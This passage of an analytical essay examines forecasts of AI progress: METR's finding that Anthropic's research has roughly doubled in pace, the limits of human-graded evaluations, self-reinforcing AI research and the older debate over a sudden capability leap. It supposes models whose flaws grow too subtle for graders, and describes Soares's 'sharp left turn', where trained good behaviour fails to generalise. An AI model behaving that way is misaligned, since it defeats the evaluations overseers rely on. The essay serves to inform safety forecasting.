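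METR's staff can mark this work today because they are better at it than the models. If that changes, scores could rise just because the models' mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose half of one model's designs are sound and the other half have an obvious flaw, which experts catch 90% of the time. The experts will approve 55% of its designs. Now suppose half of a later model's designs are also sound, but experts catch only 20% of the flawed ones because the flaws are subtle. They will approve 90% of its designs.

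Some measures don't depend on people in this way. Chess programs get their ratings by playing one another, and a computer can check a proof that no mathematician has read. Next-token prediction itself is the best counterexample to the sixth premise. Models were better at it than people by 2022, and their loss is still the easiest thing about them to forecast. Forecasters need a score that doesn't depend on human performance or judgement, and many of the abilities people care about most, such as choosing a good research question, have no such score.

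Measures that don't depend on people can also disagree. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, OpenAI's perplexity figures recently broke with their earlier trend, while Epoch AI's index and a similar one called MCI did not. METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens. A model could then get much better at predicting a single token without improving as much at working through a problem in writing. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

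### When the pace itself changes

The most direct threat to extrapolation is AI that speeds up AI research. Until recently there was little hard evidence that this was happening. In May, for example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was low. It found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence either way, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

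The best evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, they concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before.

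Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but think other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

A forecast quickly becomes badly wrong if the pace of progress doubles. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of 27 hours, that horizon has been growing tenfold a year, and a forecaster extends the trend to predict 270 hours a year from now.

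| What happens to the pace | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year | Time to reach 270 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10 times | 270 hours | 12 months |
| It rises steadily until it has doubled | 32 times | 850 hours | 9 months |
| It doubles immediately | 100 times | 2,700 hours | 6 months |

If the horizon has been growing by a factor of g each year and the pace doubles, it grows by g² over the next year, and the forecast for the end of that year is too low by a factor of g. At the roughly threefold annual growth seen before 2024, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of three instead of ten, although in both cases the horizon reaches the predicted level six months early. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending.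 METR's November figures don't yet show a slowdown.

Forecasters can adjust their trend lines when the pace changes, if they notice the change. After three months at the doubled pace, the horizon in the table would be 85 hours instead of 48. A single measurement as uncertain as METR's for Opus 4.6 would not be enough to tell the two paces apart.

A doubled pace also implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra reasons that capability depends on both training computation and better methods, and that AI research assistants mainly improve the methods. If better methods supplied 60% of the earlier growth, they would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Finding these methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so 2.7 times the progress takes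 about seven times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten times by now because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times, but METR's criticism of the earlier survey is a reason not to rely on that figure.

### Anthropic's reading and the reasons for doubt

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the change is plausibly due to AI. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of this claim. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too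 high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on anything it had observed in current ones.

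The public cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The redacted evidence may therefore be less decisive than readers might suppose.

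The public evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's explanation for the lower figure is either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A jump at the Mythos models could by itself explain the public models' scores, as Mowshowitz notes, but not those of Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

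It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond well-specified tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not increase as much because research has many bottlenecks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI put its agents' success rate at 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours. That suggests a 50% time horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks.

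The evidence still favours a real acceleration. Progress on two measures of general ability had sped up before METR's visit, and METR's staff saw much more than they could publish. But "about twice as fast" describes only one company's progress on the kinds of work that are easiest to score.

### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

A single doubling of the pace of AI progress would be a problem for forecasters only until they fitted a new line. But no straight line will fit if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback loop into stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research in total, and more research produces better AI.

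Suppose, as a simplification, that each improvement leads to another one 0.8 times as large, with no increase in computing power. The improvements then add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5 times the first one. If the ratio is 0.9, the total is 10 times the first improvement. If it is 1.1, each improvement is larger than the last and the total grows without limit. A small error in the ratio can therefore make a large difference to the forecast, and nobody can yet measure the ratio accurately.

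Davidson thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than it seemed before METR's report. It is less clear whether more labour will keep producing more research. A roughly twofold speed-up has occurred without computing power becoming a serious bottleneck, which is evidence against the strictest views about bottlenecks, but computing power could still become one later. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

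The AI Futures Project's forecasting model already included this loop. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues report that in August even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated in several ways when AI could replace a company's human researchers. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. When they instead extended the trend in researchers' reported speed-up, they got mid-2028. The estimates differ by well over a year, even though they all use recent data.

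### The older dispute over a sudden leap

People debated how abruptly AI would pass human ability long before anyone could measure a speed-up. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes an early form of this debate, in which Yudkowsky in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 argued that the change could be fast. Critics such as the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence replied that the world is too complex to predict far ahead, which limits how much intelligence can achieve. If Lawrence is right, even a very capable system will be unable to foresee many things, but we still wouldn't know how quickly it will reach that limit.

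In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the question with Christiano, who expected very fast but continuous change. Christiano argued that many companies compete to improve AI wherever doing so is profitable, so a system that transforms the world will follow slightly weaker systems that have already begun to. He had proposed a test in 2018, predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

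Yudkowsky thought that some abilities might combine to produce a leap once systems passed a threshold. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, but only humans have built rockets. He also doubted that people would get much warning from the economy, since regulation and slow adoption could hold back weaker systems until a far more powerful one arrived.

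In 2022, Nate Soares, who then led the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, predicted that a system's abilities would at some point begin to extend far beyond its training, perhaps to mastery of physics, bioengineering and psychology. He argued that the good behaviour developers had trained into it would not extend as far. Soares called this the "sharp left turn". If it happens, tests on earlier systems will give false reassurance because the methods that made those systems behave well will stop working.

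Measured progress up to late 2026 fits Christiano's account better. The largest jumps in general measures of ability amount to months of progress, and AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year well before their systems could replace researchers. AI also began to speed up research while people still directed it. AI has improved gradually even at designing evaluations, for which training provides few automatic rewards.

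This evidence counts only weakly against Yudkowsky and Soares. Neither gave a date for the leap, and smooth progress beforehand is compatible with their predictions. Yudkowsky also did somewhat better than Christiano on the one question where they both gave numbers, the Olympiad gold medal.

Christiano's economic test requires world output to complete a four-year doubling before a much faster one begins. The test is still unresolved, and it may be harder to pass than the smooth rise in ability scores suggests. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and in the mid-2020s world output was growing by about 3%. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 and progress then speeds up as sharply as some forecasters expect, there may not be time for the four-year doubling. Measured ability would then have risen continuously, as Christiano expected, but there would have been little of the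 economic warning his test requires.
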